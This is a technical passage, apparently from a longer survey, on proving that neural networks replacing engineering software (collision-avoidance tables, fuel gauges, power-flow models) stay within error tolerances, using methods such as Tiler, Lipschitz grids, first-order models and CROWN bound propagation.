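The shape of the input regions can leave gaps between checks. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues compare networks with the collision-avoidance table they replace. The table gives an intruder's position as a distance and an angle, while the networks take two perpendicular distances, so a rectangular cell of the table becomes a piece of a ring with curved sides. Verifiers typically need input regions with flat sides and no dents. Irfan and colleagues fit a four-sided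 region inside each piece of ring, so any counterexample belongs to the cell. That is the right choice for finding faults, but it leaves slivers along the curved edges that no check covers. A proof for the whole domain needs regions that contain the pieces, even though some counterexamples may then fall outside the cell.

Checking small regions around test inputs usually leaves large parts of the domain unchecked. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, object that such checks give no guarantee for inputs far from the known ones, and that a network in use will very likely meet such inputs. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the Airbus stress networks, where they checked the surroundings of 1,000 test points. Those networks take 216 loads as inputs, so even if each checked region spanned half the range of every load,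 the 1,000 regions together would fill less than one part in 10⁶² of the domain.

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding a network's inputs to a fixed set of values, which also leaves finitely many checks. All inputs that round to the same point get the same output, so running the network once at each point replaces the verifier's analysis of its neurons. Unless the software also rounds its inputs, its output can still vary among inputs that round to the same point, so m and M remain necessary. The ACAS Xu table rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point. If a network rounded to the same grid, comparing the two at every grid point would be a complete proof.

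### When a check fails

On the cell from 3.9 to 4.1, a verifier can return x = 3.9 as a counterexample for the ten-neuron network, because the output there is 15.3 and the lower limit is 15.97. The reference value at 3.9 is 15.21, so the network's relative error is only about 0.6%. The counterexample violates the local check but does not disprove the original claim, because the check compares the output with every value that f takes in the cell, while the claim compares it only with f(3.9).

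To resolve this, the engineer runs f at any counterexample the verifier returns. If the error there exceeds the tolerance, the claim is false and the search ends. Otherwise the engineer splits the cell and tries again with the new, wider limits. In Clavière's description of the method at Collins Aerospace, a failed region leads to more runs of the reference function to produce new data, and then to a finer partition.

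Checks can also end undecided, and sometimes most of them do. MathWorks' software tutorial *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* divides the range of each of five inputs into 12 parts, which gives 248,832 boxes, and tries to prove that the network's advisory stays the same throughout each box. It succeeds for 35.5% of them. The remaining 160,498 are listed as "unproven", and none as violated. Many of the unproven boxes probably contain a change of advisory, since the network has to switch advisories somewhere, but the result doesn't establish this for any particular box.

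If the claim is false and both f and N are continuous, repeated splitting will eventually find a violation. Continuity means that the violating inputs fill a region of some width, such as the interval from 1.06 to 1.80 where the nine-neuron network's error exceeds the 5% tolerance. Once the cells are small enough, the centre of one falls inside that region, and running both programs at that point shows the violation.

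### When splitting must succeed

Splitting also has to succeed eventually when the claim is true with something to spare. Suppose the domain is a box that includes its edges, f is continuous and never zero on it, and the network's worst relative error is ε′, strictly less than ε. Take f positive; the negative case works the same way with the signs reversed. In any cell,

N(x) ≤ (1 + ε′)f(x) ≤ (1 + ε′)M,

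N(x) ≥ (1 − ε′)f(x) ≥ (1 − ε′)m.

By the first line, N is below the upper limit (1 + ε)m whenever M/m ≤ (1 + ε)/(1 + ε′). By the second, N is above the lower limit (1 − ε)M whenever M/m ≤ (1 − ε′)/(1 − ε). Both of these bounds on M/m are greater than 1. If a continuous function is never zero on a closed box, it stays at least some fixed distance from zero there, so M/m is as close to 1 as required in every cell once the cells are small enough. A finite number of cells is therefore enough. With a tolerance floor, the argument also holds where f passes through zero, because the tolerance is never less than a.

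This assumes that the engineer's enclosure of f and the verifier's enclosure of N both tighten as the cells shrink. Lipschitz continuity is the usual reason they do. Claviere and colleagues rely on it when they divide the possible starting positions of an aircraft encounter into 198,764 pieces, since smaller pieces give more precise results. Even then, the check may need many cells and may not finish in a reasonable time.

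The spare margin determines how small the cells have to be. The ten-neuron network's worst error is about 4.17%, at x = 1.2 and x = 2.4, which leaves a spare margin of 0.83 percentage points. By the formulas above, a cell is certain to pass if x² varies by no more than 0.8% within it. Around x = 4, where the network is more accurate, cells in which x² varies by more than 4% still pass.

If the error reaches the tolerance exactly, splitting can go on forever. Let f(x) = x and N(x) = 1.05x on the domain from 1 to 10, with a tolerance of 5%. The relative error is exactly 5% everywhere, so the claim is true. But the check on a cell from m to M requires 1.05M ≤ 1.05m, which is false whenever M is greater than m. If the tolerance is raised to 5.1%, narrow enough cells pass the check and the splitting ends.

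Jumps in f cause a different problem. The nearest-grid-point rule makes the ACAS Xu scores jump halfway between neighbouring grid points, and a cell that contains a jump keeps the same m and M however small it gets. A continuous network can't be within an absolute tolerance a of both sides of a jump larger than 2a, so the claim itself is false there. The engineer has to loosen the tolerance near jumps or compare the network with a smoother version of the table.

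### Stability is only part of the error

Stability checks like the bow tie also use an input box and two fixed limits, but they centre the limits on the network's own output. The triangle inequality gives the relation between stability and accuracy:

|N(x) − f(x)| ≤ |N(x) − N(c)| + |N(c) − f(c)| + |f(c) − f(x)|.

A stability proof bounds only the first term on the right. The second term is the network's error at the centre, which we can find by running the network and the software once each. The third is the change in the software's output between c and x, and bounding it requires knowledge of f across the cell. In the last section's stress example, the three terms were 5, 2 and 4.9.

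Checking accuracy is no harder computationally than checking stability. The check |N(x) − y| ≤ ε|y| − (1 + ε)Lr uses the same box and network as a stability check, but its limits are centred on the software's output instead of the network's, and they are narrower because f may vary within the box. Existing tools for proving stability can therefore prove accuracy too, if y and L are known.

A 5% accuracy proof for these surrogates would need smaller boxes, however, and many more of them. The Airbus property lets every load vary by 5%. If stress in a part is proportional to the loads, raising or lowering all the loads together by 5% changes the stress by 5%. In such a box M/m is at least 1.05/0.95, which is the largest ratio that a 5% tolerance permits. The band therefore has no width, and a network could pass only by returning one constant value throughout the box.

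MathWorks' tutorial series shows how easily the two properties can be confused. Its overview page, *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, describes the series as showing how to verify that the networks "correctly and reliably reproduce the predictions of the lookup tables". But in the step that covers the whole domain, the program takes the expected advisory for each box from the network's own output at the centre, not from the lookup table. MathWorks notes that a user who knows the true answer at each centre can use it instead. That would supply the second term but not the third, because each box spans more than 5,000 feet of distance to the other aircraft, and the table's advisory can change within a box.

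A single set of boxes without gaps is enough to check accuracy over a whole domain, because accuracy concerns one input at a time. It isn't enough for stability, which concerns pairs of neighbouring inputs. Two neighbours may lie on opposite sides of a border between boxes, where no single check covers both. MathWorks proposes 32 overlapping grids, each shifted by half a box width in some combination of directions. The tutorial's printed code shifts them by a full width, which puts every shifted box exactly on top of an existing one, so pairs across a border remain unchecked.

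### Yang and Rinard's tiles

Yichen Yang and Martin Rinard published an early general form of the method in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), which they present as the first proof that a network is correct to within a tolerance for every input of interest. Their network uses a camera image of a road to estimate the camera's sideways offset from the centreline and its viewing angle. This problem was harder than replacing software because no formula computes the offset and angle from the pixels, although one does compute the image from the camera's position.

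Their program, Tiler, therefore divides up the camera positions instead of the images. For each small range of positions it takes four numbers. The true value lies between l and u, which are simply the ends of the range. The program then computes, pixel by pixel, a box that contains every image the camera could take from those positions, and a solver finds the smallest and largest network outputs over that box, l′ and u′. The error for that tile is at most

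e = max(u′ − l, u − l′).

The largest e over all tiles is a global error bound. The local error bound for an image is the largest e among the boxes that contain it, because the same image might come from more than one position and the bound must hold for each. A surrogate's input has only one correct output, so if several cells contain the input, the engineer can use the smallest of their bounds.

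Tiler reports how large the error can be, whereas the checks earlier in this section start from a tolerance and end in yes or no. The same four numbers serve both purposes. For positive f, the relative error in a cell is at most

max(u′/l − 1, 1 − l′/u),

and this is at most ε exactly when the local check passes. For the ten-neuron network between 3.98 and 4.02 it comes to 2.1%, although the true error there never exceeds about 0.12%. Nearly all the difference comes from the movement of x² within the cell.

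The experiment covered an offset range of 80 length units, each about 5 centimetres, and an angle range of 120 degrees. It split this domain into 960,000 tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, with four optimisation problems per tile. The solver took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

| | Offset (units) | Angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Global error bound | 12.66 | 7.13 |
| Bound as a share of the range | 15.8% | 5.94% |
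| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 | 4.08 |

The true worst error in the offset is therefore between 9.12 and 12.66 units, or roughly 46 to 63 centimetres. That is a poor result for a camera on a road, and most of it comes from the network itself, since sampling found actual errors as large as 9.12 units. The global bound is also far above the error at most positions. Yang and Rinard proved that the offset error is below 2.65 units, about 13 centimetres, for 99% of positions, so the large errors are confined to a small part of the domain.

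They give two reasons for the remaining gap between the bounds and the sampled errors. First, Tiler compares the whole range of true values with the whole range of outputs, so even a perfect network would get a bound equal to the width of the tile. With tiles this small, this can add at most 0.1 to a bound. Second, a box of pixel values also contains many images that the camera could never take, and the network's outputs on those images widen the range from l′ to u′. This second effect must explain most of the gap, apart from any errors that the sampling missed. An ordinary surrogate avoids the second problem when it takes the same numbers as the software it replaces, because each cell is then a box of network inputs.

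Yang and Rinard tried tile sizes from 0.05 to 0.8. Smaller tiles gave tighter bounds, but the total computing time was lowest at around 0.2 and rose in both directions. Tiles smaller than that created more problems to solve. With larger tiles there were fewer problems, but each took much longer because more of the network's neurons could be either on or off within a tile, and the solver had to consider both possibilities.

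The method needs an exact description of how a position becomes an image, which isn't available for a real camera. In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) replace the camera formula with a second neural network that generates images from a few meaningful quantities, and prove error bounds over intervals of those quantities. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, and its value depends on how closely those images resemble real ones.

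## Bounding the original software between known points

A verifier bounds only the network. The limits it checks the network against come from the reference function, and if they are wrong, the proof can't be trusted, however good the verifier is. If the engineer believes that x² never exceeds 9.5 in the earlier cell from x = 3 to x = 3.1, when it really reaches 9.61, the lower limit for a 5% tolerance drops from about 9.13 to about 9.03. A network that returns 9.05 at x = 3.1 then passes the check with an error of 5.8%.

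The enclosure of f also needs a proof. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, the tiles provided it without extra work, but for most engineering software it takes work, and the right method depends on how much the engineer knows about f. The engineer may have a table with a rule for reading it, a formula, or only some outputs and a limit on how fast they can change.

### Tables and the grid method

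A table with a stated interpolation rule is the easiest case. Under the nearest-grid-point rule of ACAS Xu, f is constant around each grid point, so m and M are equal there. In many other engineering tables, f(x) is a weighted average of the values stored at the corners of the cell that contains x. The average can't lie outside the range of those values. With two inputs the cell has four corners, and if they hold 10, 11, 12 and 15, m is exactly 10 and M is exactly 15.

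Zakrzewski's patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, which uses aircraft fuel gauges as its example, makes this point but incorrectly adds that f always rises or always falls along any straight line through a table cell. If two opposite corners hold 0 and the other two hold 1, f rises from 0 to 0.5 along the diagonal between the zeros and then falls back to 0. The corner values still bound f, because f is a weighted average of them everywhere in the cell.

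Today an engineer could give m and M to a verifier, but no off-the-shelf verifier existed around 2000, so the network needed bounds from testing too. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, measured the error at every point of a uniform grid and used the maximum growth rates of both functions to bound the error between grid points.

With one input the argument is short. Let two neighbouring grid points be h apart, let e₁ and e₂ be the values of N − f there, and let K_N and K_f be Lipschitz constants for the network and the table. The error can change no faster than K_N + K_f. At a distance t from the left-hand grid point, therefore,

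N(x) − f(x) ≤ e₁ + (K_N + K_f)·t

N(x) − f(x) ≤ e₂ + (K_N + K_f)·(h − t).

Averaging the two lines removes t:

N(x) − f(x) ≤ (e₁ + e₂)/2 + (K_N + K_f)·h/2.

The lower bound is the same with a minus sign before the last term. With n inputs, the average covers all 2ⁿ corners of a grid cell, and h/2 becomes the largest average distance from any point in the cell to the corners. For a three-input cell with equal sides h, that distance is about 1.12h.

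The network's growth rate comes straight from its weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the patent gives

K_N = s·(|w₁|·‖v₁‖ + |w₂|·‖v₂‖ + …),

where ‖v₁‖ is the length of the first neuron's list of input weights, w₁ is the weight on that neuron's output, and s is the steepest slope of the nonlinear function inside the neurons. This constant is safe but often too large, because it assumes that all the neurons are at their steepest at the same input and push the output the same way. For the two-neuron network that computes |x|, the formula gives 2, and the true figure is 1. Zakrzewski suggests recomputing the constant for each small cell, where most neurons are nowhere near their steepest.

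In the running example, the ten-neuron network is the straight line 19x − 90 between x = 9 and x = 10, and its worst error against x² is 0.25, at x = 9.5. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the error stays within 0.3 across this range. K_N is 19 and K_f is 20, so the bound adds 19.5h to the average of the errors at neighbouring grid points, and the proof needs 390 intervals.

Nearly all of that effort is wasted. Both functions climb steeply, but they climb together, and the gap between them never changes faster than 1 unit per unit of x. The patent contains a sharper bound that subtracts the slopes from each other before doing anything else. For one input it comes to

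N(x) − f(x) ≤ (e₁ + e₂)/2 + G·h/2 + K′·h²/4.

G is the fastest rate at which the error rises as x moves into the interval from either end. K′ is a limit on how fast the slopes can change, and it is the sum of a Lipschitz constant for the slope of N and one for the slope of f. In the example, K′ is 2 and five intervals are enough.

The sharper bound requires a slope that doesn't jump. Zakrzewski's networks meet this requirement because their neurons use smooth functions. A ReLU network has kinks where its slope jumps, although the ten-neuron network has none between 9 and 10. An interpolated table also has kinks, at the boundaries between its cells. The patent therefore uses a test grid that matches or subdivides the table's grid, so that no test cell straddles a kink.

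The difficulty is the number of grid points, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The patent's example of a fuel table has three inputs, so 100 grid values per input make a million points, which is manageable. With seven inputs, as in the ACAS Xu table, 100 values per input make 10¹⁴ points, which would take about three years at a million evaluations per second. A few years later, Zakrzewski's *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* used statistical analysis to reduce the number of samples, but this yields a confidence level instead of a proof.

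Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended the Lipschitz approach to networks built from polynomials, again as replacements for lookup tables. The slope of a polynomial usually grows without limit, so the Lipschitz constants for such a network can hold only inside a bounded domain. The US Federal Aviation Administration was then qualifying a software tool based on their methods for use in flight control.

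### When the software is a formula

A formula tells the engineer the slope of f at every point and how sharply f can bend, which is much more than a growth rate. Between 3.9 and 4.1, as the previous section found, x² lies between the lines 8x − 16 and 8x − 15.99. The lower line is the tangent at x = 4, so x² equals its tangent plus a remainder between 0 and 0.01. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* calls this a certified first-order model and builds such models automatically. In general,

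f(x) = f(c) + J(c)·(x − c) + r, with R_min ≤ r ≤ R_max for every x in the cell,

where c is the centre of the cell and J(c) lists the slopes of f at c, one for each input.

The tangent allows wider cells because the remainder shrinks with the square of the cell's width. Near x = 4, two constant limits could bound x² to within 0.01 only on a cell about 0.00125 wide. The tangent does so on a cell 0.2 wide, 160 times wider. With two inputs and similar curvature in both, this would reduce the number of cells by a factor of about 160², or 25,600.

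The method bounds the remainder using the second derivative. With one input, if the second derivative never exceeds B in size, the remainder is at most Bδ²/2 in size, where δ is half the width of the cell. For x² with δ = 0.1, that gives a remainder between −0.01 and 0.01. Since x² always curves upwards, it never falls below its tangent, so the range tightens to 0 to 0.01. A long formula is a chain of simple functions, which the program works through from the inside out. At each step it multiplies the remainder so far by the slope of the next function and adds that function's own remainder.

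For a fixed tolerance ε, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Divide the domain into boxes and put them on a stack. Several processors take boxes from the stack and work in parallel.
2. Compute the first-order model of f on the box, treating each output separately.
3. If R_max − R_min is larger than ε, halve the box and return both halves to the stack. This step doesn't involve the network at all.
4. Otherwise, have the verifier Marabou search the box for an x at which f(c) + J(c)·(x − c) + R_max − N(x) ≥ ε, or at which N(x) − f(c) − J(c)·(x − c) − R_min ≥ ε.
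5. If Marabou proves that there is no such x, mark the box as certified.
6. If Marabou finds one, compute the real error there. Record a counterexample if the error exceeds ε, and halve the box if it doesn't.

Halving every side of a box with seven inputs would produce 128 new boxes, so the program halves only one side. To choose it, the program moves a short distance from the centre along each input that enters the formula f nonlinearly, and gives priority to the input along which the tangent's error grows fastest. Inputs that enter f linearly mostly don't need splitting, but the program can still split along one that makes the network's output hard to analyse.

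Between 9 and 10, with ε = 0.3, the algorithm finishes after a single box. The tangent at 9.5 is 19x − 90.25 and the remainder lies between 0 and 0.25, so f lies between 19x − 90.25 and 19x − 90. The network's line is 19x − 90, the same as the upper bound, so its error is at most 0.25, which is less than ε. The grid method needed 390 intervals to prove the same claim, or five with the sharper formula.

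A formula can provide a bound even where there is no Lipschitz constant. The function √x becomes infinitely steep at x = 0, so it has no Lipschitz constant on a cell that touches zero. But √x curves downwards everywhere, so it never rises above a tangent, and the gap below the tangent is largest at one end of the cell. On the cell from 0 to 0.02, the tangent at the centre is 0.1 + 5(x − 0.01), and the largest gap is 0.05, at x = 0.

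The earlier *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2022) gives the formula and the network together to dReal, a solver that accepts nonlinear formulas directly. The program trains a network on samples, then has dReal search the whole domain for an input where the error exceeds ε. If dReal finds one, the program adds it and some nearby points to the training data and trains again. If dReal proves that there is none, the bound holds. This method needs no enclosure of f, but the solver has to handle the nonlinear formula and all the neurons at once. The networks in the main experiments had between 10 and 28 hidden neurons, and certification took most of the time.

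*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* ran both methods on networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and gave dReal an hour for each. Some of the results:

| System | Inputs | First-order models | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.35 s | 235 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 19 s | No answer in an hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 69 s | No answer in an hour |
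| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 95 s | No answer in an hour |

The first-order method certified the entire domain for all ten systems with networks of this size, including two whose formulas have infinitely steep points. On the water tank it was about 820 times faster, and parallel work can explain at most a factor of eight, because the computer had eight cores. However, the formulas are short. The water level in the tank, for example, changes at a rate of 1.5 − √x, and none of the ten systems is as complicated as an industrial simulation.

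When the claim is false, dReal returns one counterexample and no information about the rest of the domain, while the first-order method reports which boxes it has certified. In a test on a network that predicts 50 future states of a simple system, this method certified 99.03% of the domain in under three minutes and found 29 violations of the 0.1 tolerance. All 29 came from two inputs near a corner of the domain, each of which caused violations at many time steps, even though the network's mean squared error on validation data was only 0.002.

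The reference function can also be another neural network. The same researchers trained a network with 4.2 million parameters to imitate a chaotic system with three variables, then a second network with 67,000 parameters to imitate the first. A ReLU network has no second derivative at its kinks, so they found the enclosing lines with CROWN, a method that replaces each neuron by an upper and a lower line and carries these back through the network. Checking the small network against the large one, with a tolerance of 0.6, took 89 hours and about 3.5 million boxes. Checks against other complicated functions may be similarly slow, since this one took thousands of times as long as the seven-input spacecraft example despite having only three inputs.

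Bounds can also use polynomials of higher degree than a straight line. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) combines automatic domain splitting with polynomial bounds to assess networks that steer spacecraft.

### Power-flow equations and the network in one problem

If the software's equations are simple enough, the engineer can skip the separate enclosure and put f and N into the same optimisation problem. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* does this for electricity grids. The power-flow equations take the voltage at every bus (a junction in the grid) and give the power injected at each bus and the squared current in each line. Every term in these equations is a number times the product of two voltages. The problem is to find the largest value of f(x) − N(x) over all permitted voltages,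 with an on/off variable for each ReLU neuron.

The products and the on/off variables together make the problem very hard to solve exactly, so the method solves an easier one whose answer can only be too large. A one-variable version shows the idea. Replace x² by a new variable X, which the solver may choose freely as long as it respects certain inequalities that x² satisfies. Such inequalities come from multiplying simpler ones. If x lies between 1 and 10, then (x − 1)(10 − x) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

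X ≤ 11x − 10.

At x = 5.5 this allows X to be as large as 50.5, although x² is 30.25. With only this upper limit on X, the solver would report that the ten-neuron network underestimates x² by up to 20. That bound is valid but useless, because the network never underestimates x².

Adding more products tightens the bound, especially products that involve the inequalities describing the neurons. But there are far too many to include them all, since even the smallest grid in the study has 398 inequalities and therefore 158,404 products. The program starts with a few, solves the problem, adds the products that the solution violates most, and solves again. Every round produces a valid bound at least as good as the last, so the engineer can stop as soon as the bound is small enough.

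The researchers compared their bounds with those that Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, found for the exact problem in the same amount of time. The table gives the results for active power at five well-connected buses in each grid. A ratio of 10 means that Gurobi's bound was ten times as large.

| Buses | Network inputs | ReLU neurons | Mean ratio | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 27 | 25 | 10.1 | 12 s |
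| 57 | 113 | 50 | 3.7 | 274 s |
| 118 | 235 | 75 | 2.2 | 773 s |
| 200 | 399 | 100 | 949 | 2,297 s |

The new method handles many more inputs than the three or seven of the other methods because it doesn't divide the domain into cells. However, the networks are tiny, each with a single hidden layer that learns a correction to a linear approximation of the physics. For reactive power on the 118-bus grid, Gurobi's bounds were slightly better on average than the new method's.

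These ratios compare one upper bound with another, so they don't show much about how close either is to the worst error. A bound ten times smaller than Gurobi's could still be ten times too large. In the study, the true answer is known for one case, the squared voltage at one bus of the 57-bus grid, because Gurobi solved that problem exactly. The new method came within 5% of the answer. Gurobi was almost a hundred times faster.

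The problem also excludes inputs for which the network's own outputs fall outside the grid's operating limits. If the network wrongly predicts an overloaded line, that input is left out of the comparison, however large the error. This makes sense when the surrogate is part of a planning program that rejects overloaded grids anyway, but an operator who reads the predictions directly would have no guarantee for those inputs. The solver also had numerical trouble in several tests and needed looser tolerances, so the bounds are not proven to full numerical precision.

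### The fuel gauge

An aircraft fuel gauge has to infer the mass of fuel from sensor readings in the tank. The engineer's software is a forward model that computes the readings from the mass, so the network must invert it. In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, the forward model takes the fuel mass, the aircraft's roll and pitch, and the air pressure, and returns nine pressure readings and three accelerations, all with random noise.

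Zakrzewski's patent also covers this problem, but its method converts the forward model into lookup tables and lays a grid over them. The later study instead encloses each nonlinear function in the model's formulas between two broken lines, one above and one below. Between x = 1 and x = 15, for example, five segments below x² and four above it are never further from the curve than 2% of the function's range. Broken lines have the same mathematical form as a ReLU network, so one optimisation problem with linear constraints and on/off variables can represent both. A solver then searches for the state and noise that make the gauge's error largest. The enclosed model allows everything the original does and a little more, so the resulting bound may be too high but can't be too low.

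The method needs no grid in principle, but this application had one because the researchers had no formula for the shape of the tank, and the height of the fuel above each sensor depends on that shape. They used tables computed from a design model of the tank and treated them as correct. This led to 7,488 separate problems, which 148 processor cores solved in about an hour and a half.

The researchers then compared the proved bounds with the largest errors in 63,000 random samples for each range of fuel mass. The bounds were much higher, either because the broken lines were too loose or because the samples had missed the worst cases. To find out which, the researchers ran the original forward model and the network on the solver's worst input in each cell. The errors were close to the proved bounds, so the gap was mostly due to the samples missing the worst cases. With four state variables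 and twelve noise variables, random sampling rarely hits the worst combination.

The worst errors were around 15%, and most cells had errors between 5% and 10%, so the network would probably need more training. The guarantee also leaves out the most extreme noise. Noise that follows a bell curve has no upper limit, so the study capped each of the twelve noise variables at three standard deviations, which covers 99.73% of cases for one variable. For all twelve together, the coverage is 0.9973¹², or 96.81%, so the bound doesn't apply to about one set of readings in 31.

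### Growth rates that come from samples

Many simulations have neither a table rule nor an analysable formula. The engineer can still run them and use the check from the previous section, which needs only one known value y and a Lipschitz constant L. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* includes this option for functions without a usable formula and describes it as conservative.

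Sometimes L can be proved. For an interpolated table, the slope along each input is at most the largest difference between neighbouring entries divided by their spacing. If the stress in an aircraft part is a fixed weighted sum of the loads, L can be calculated from the weights. When there is no proof, which is more common, it is tempting to estimate L by running the simulation at many points and taking the largest slope between neighbouring points.

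Any error in this estimate is on the dangerous side. No slope between two samples can exceed the true L, so the largest sampled slope is either exact or too small. For x² on the cell from 3.98 to 4.02, samples at 3.98, 4 and 4.02 give slopes of 7.98 and 8.02, but the smallest valid L is 8.04. Engineers can multiply the estimate by a safety factor, and 1.1 is plenty for a smooth function like this one.

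No factor protects against behavior that the samples miss. Suppose the software contains a forgotten correction that adds 3 to the output when x is between 4.001 and 4.002. Samples 0.01 apart miss it, and the estimated L looks reasonable. The ten-neuron network then passes the check, although its relative error at x = 4.0015 is almost 16%.

When the constant L is estimated, the verifier's result is still a theorem, but a conditional one: if f changes no faster than L in this cell, then the error is within the tolerance. The written claim should state this condition along with the tolerance and the domain, because someone who knows the software may be able to confirm or refute it.

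The engineer can also turn the calculation round and ask how wrong the estimate could be. Let d be the largest distance between N and y that the verifier proves for a cell. The check then holds for every L up to

(ε|y| − d) / ((1 + ε)r).

For the ten-neuron network on the cell from 3.98 to 4.02, d is 0.18 and the formula gives a limit on L of about 29.5. The 5% guarantee therefore holds even if f changes more than three times as fast as estimated. Reporting this limit for the tightest cell would be more informative than a safety factor and would take no extra work. Smaller cells raise the limit, and with r = 0.002 the guarantee holds for any L up to about 370.

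### Branches, jumps and loops

Engineering code contains many if-statements, and some of them produce only a kink in the output rather than a jump. For example, a pressure sensor in a fuel tank measures the weight of the fuel above it, but reads only air pressure once the fuel surface falls below it. The forward model expresses this as the maximum of zero and the fuel's height above the sensor, which is a ReLU. An optimisation problem can represent this function with one on/off variable, and CROWN can enclose it between two lines.

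For other branches, the engineer can analyse the two sides separately and place cell borders along the line where they meet. This is easy if the condition concerns a single input, such as an altitude above 10,000 feet. A condition that compares two inputs cuts diagonally through a grid of boxes, so some boxes contain both sides. In those boxes, m has to be the smaller of the two minimums and M the larger of the two maximums. At a kink, this enclosure still tightens as the boxes shrink.

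Bounding the software's output between known points fails where the output jumps, as the previous section explained. Instead of loosening the tolerance there, the engineer can leave the if-statement that causes the jump in ordinary code and train a separate network for each side. Each network then approximates a function without the jump, and the engineer proves that it stays within tolerance on its own part of the domain. This works only if the engineer knows where the jump is, which usually means reading the source code. Running the program can reveal a jump, but no finite number of runs can rule one out.

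Many simulations repeat a calculation until successive answers differ by less than some threshold. A slight change in the input can make the loop run one more time, causing a small, easily overlooked jump in the output, and a program with such jumps has no Lipschitz constant. If the engineer can prove that the program always stops within a distance η of the exact solution, they can bound its output by enclosing the exact solution and widening the enclosure by η on each side. A small difference between successive answers alone doesn't prove this, because a slowly converging loop can stop far from the solution. Where the software solves a known equation, it may be easier to check the network's output against the equation instead of the software. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) develops verification algorithms for networks that solve partial differential equations, whatever the training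 method.

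## How a verifier decides one local check

Take the cell from x = 3.98 to x = 4.02 again, with a 5% tolerance on x². The network's output has to stay between 15.35 and 16.63 there. Rounding those limits inwards, to 15.4 and 16.6, makes the check slightly stricter and the arithmetic easier. The ten-neuron network is too easy for this purpose, because it adds up neurons that all rise with x, and even simple interval arithmetic gives its exact range. A network whose neurons partly cancel is more typical:

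N(x) = 15.5 + ReLU(50x − 199.5) − ReLU(50x − 200.5).

If s stands for 50(x − 4), the cell runs from s = −1 to s = 1 and the network becomes

N = 15.5 + ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s − 0.5).

The output is 15.5 up to s = −0.5, rises to 16.5 at s = 0.5 and stays there. So the check is true, and the network is within about 2.6% of x² throughout the cell. Nobody can graph a network with hundreds of inputs, so a verifier has to decide the check by calculation.

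### Searching for a counterexample

Trying to prove the check false first often takes the least computation. Training software can compute the gradient, which is how fast the network's output changes as each input changes. A program can therefore start at any point in the cell and repeatedly step in the direction that moves the output toward a limit. If a step leaves the cell, the program moves the point back to the edge. This method is projected gradient descent (PGD), and researchers who use it to fool image classifiers call it an adversarial attack.

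A search for a counterexample starts at s = 0, where the output is 16, and increases s in steps of 0.25. The output rises to 16.25 and then to 16.5. If the upper limit were 16.4, the second step would have found a counterexample. With the real limit of 16.6, the search stops at 16.5 because the slope there is zero. This doesn't prove that the output stays within the limit, since it could still exceed 16.6 at a point the search didn't reach. A search that starts at s = 0.75 doesn't move, because the output is flat there. In practice, programs start from many points at once, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes.

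### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Interval arithmetic passes ranges forward through the network. In this cell, s + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1.5. The second neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5. The network's output is therefore at most 15.5 + 1.5 − 0 = 17 and at least 15.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 15.

The range from 15 to 17 contains every possible output but is twice as wide as the true range. An output of 17 would require the first neuron to be 1.5, which happens only at s = 1, and the second to be 0, which happens only when s is 0.5 or less. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, not how the neuron's value depends on s.

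CROWN keeps s in the calculation by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through its kink. If z can't change sign in the cell, no approximation is necessary, because the neuron's output is either always z or always 0.

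To bound the network from above, CROWN uses the upper line for the first neuron, which the network adds, and the lower line for the second, which it subtracts:

N ≤ 15.5 + 0.75(s + 1) − α(s − 0.5).

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 17 at s = 1, and with α = 1 it reaches 17 at s = −1, so neither choice improves on interval arithmetic. With α = 0.75, the two terms in s cancel and the bound is 16.625 for the whole cell. A similar calculation gives a lower bound of 15.375. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can't make a proof wrong. The original CROWN sets α by a quick rule, while its successor α-CROWN adjusts α by gradient steps to tighten the bound.

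In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and replaces the last layer of neurons with their bounding lines, then the layer before it, until only the inputs are left. According to Li and colleagues, this takes about as long as computing a gradient. CROWN first needs the bounds l and u for every neuron. *Introducing DECOMON Verification for Neural Networks* (Ducoffe, 2025) lists several ways to get them. A forward pass of interval arithmetic is quick. Running CROWN separately on each neuron, as if that neuron were the network's output, takes longer but usually gives tighter bounds.

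The new range, 15.375 to 16.625, extends past each limit by only 0.025, but the check is still undecided. Like interval bounds, linear bounds can prove a check but can't refute one.

### Splitting the cell or a neuron

If the verifier cuts the cell at s = 0, linear bounds are enough. In the left half, the second neuron is always off, and the output lies between 15.5 and 16. In the right half, the first neuron is always on, and α = 1 gives

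N ≤ 15.5 + (s + 0.5) − (s − 0.5) = 16.5.

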